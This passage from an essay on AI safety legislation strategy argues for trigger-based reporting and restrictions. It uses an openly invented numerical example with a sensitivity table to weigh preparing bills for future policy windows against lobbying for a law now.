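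Some duties therefore cannot wait for a trigger. The government needs reports on incidents, capabilities and automated research from the start so that it can judge whether the conditions for stricter rules have been met. Once they have been met, outside audits, limits on internal use or a power to stop training could take effect automatically. Legislators who doubt that AI is dangerous would be voting for immediate reporting and for restrictions that apply only if the reports are alarming.

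Economic figures could still have a modest role in such a law. For example, if employment in jobs exposed to AI fell by a fixed amount, the law could require the labor and commerce departments to publish a joint report within 60 days on what AI systems can do and how fast businesses are adopting them, and require committees to hold hearings on it. That would create a regular occasion to discuss dangerous models during a debate about jobs, without obliging Congress to pass anything.

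### A worked comparison

Suppose a policy window has a 30 percent chance of opening in any given year. The chance of at least one opening over two years is 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent. Suppose a safety law would have a 5 percent chance of passing in that window if nobody had prepared, and a 25 percent chance if someone had. Preparation would then add 0.51 × 20, or 10.2 percentage points, to the chance of a law passing.

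That figure holds only if every window opens early enough for the law to prevent harm. If only 30 percent of them do, the gain falls to 0.3 × 10.2, or 3.1 points. If a group could spend the same money pushing for a law immediately and raise the chance of passing one in time by 3 points, the two strategies would be about equally good.

All of these numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them:

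| What changes | Gain from preparing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.1 |
| Yearly chance of a window is 10% | 1.1 |
| Yearly chance of a window is 50% | 4.5 |
| Preparation raises success only from 5% to 10% | 0.8 |
| Other groups' drafts already give a law a 15% chance | 1.5 |
| 10% of windows open early enough | 1.0 |
| 60% of windows open early enough | 6.1 |
| All windows open early enough | 10.2 |

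The share of windows that open early enough has the widest plausible range. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly through the economy might estimate it at nearly 100 percent, which would make preparation more than three times as valuable as pushing now. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research in 2027 might estimate it at 10 percent or less for windows opened by layoffs, and would spend most of the money on pushing now. Incidents or elections could open windows much sooner than layoffs do, so the share is higher for a proposal useful in several kinds of window.

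The row on other groups' drafts also matters after December 2026. Several strong safety bills are already in circulation, so another full bill would probably add little. A new group might do more good by estimating those bills' costs, finding Republican sponsors or drafting amendments to cover what the bills leave out.

Over four years, the chance of at least one window would rise to 76 percent, but this doesn't necessarily make preparation more valuable, because windows in the third and fourth years are less likely to open in time. The gain from pushing now is also uncertain. A group with a committed sponsor might gain much more than 3 points, while a group that no legislator will meet might gain nothing.

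Preparing and pushing involve much of the same work, although the comparison treats them as alternatives. A lobbyist who asks a senator to introduce a bill this year needs text, a cost estimate and endorsements, all of which can be reused if the bill fails. The bill's author can use legislators' objections to revise it, and the senator's staff will remember the proposal. If a group had the resources to do both in full, the gains in this example would add up to about 6 points.

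For a group with half as much money for each strategy, the choice depends on how quickly the benefits diminish. If half the effort achieves 70 percent of each gain, dividing the money produces about 4.3 points, more than either strategy alone. If half the effort achieves only 30 percent, dividing it produces 1.8 points, and the group should specialize. The second case may be realistic for a very small organization. CAIP concluded that it could not let go of one of its two lobbyists without losing regular contact with important offices, so a group that size might leave the economic analysis to a partner.

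Pushing now could also hurt later chances by giving opponents time to organize, as Leicht believes happened with SB 1047. Suppose an early campaign reduces a prepared bill's chance in a window from 25 to 20 percent. If 30 percent of windows open early enough, the loss is 0.51 × 0.3 × 5, or about 0.8 points, much less than the 3 points gained by pushing. If all windows open early enough, the loss is about 2.6 points, almost as much as the gain. The case for holding back a campaign is therefore strongest for people who are confident there is plenty of time.
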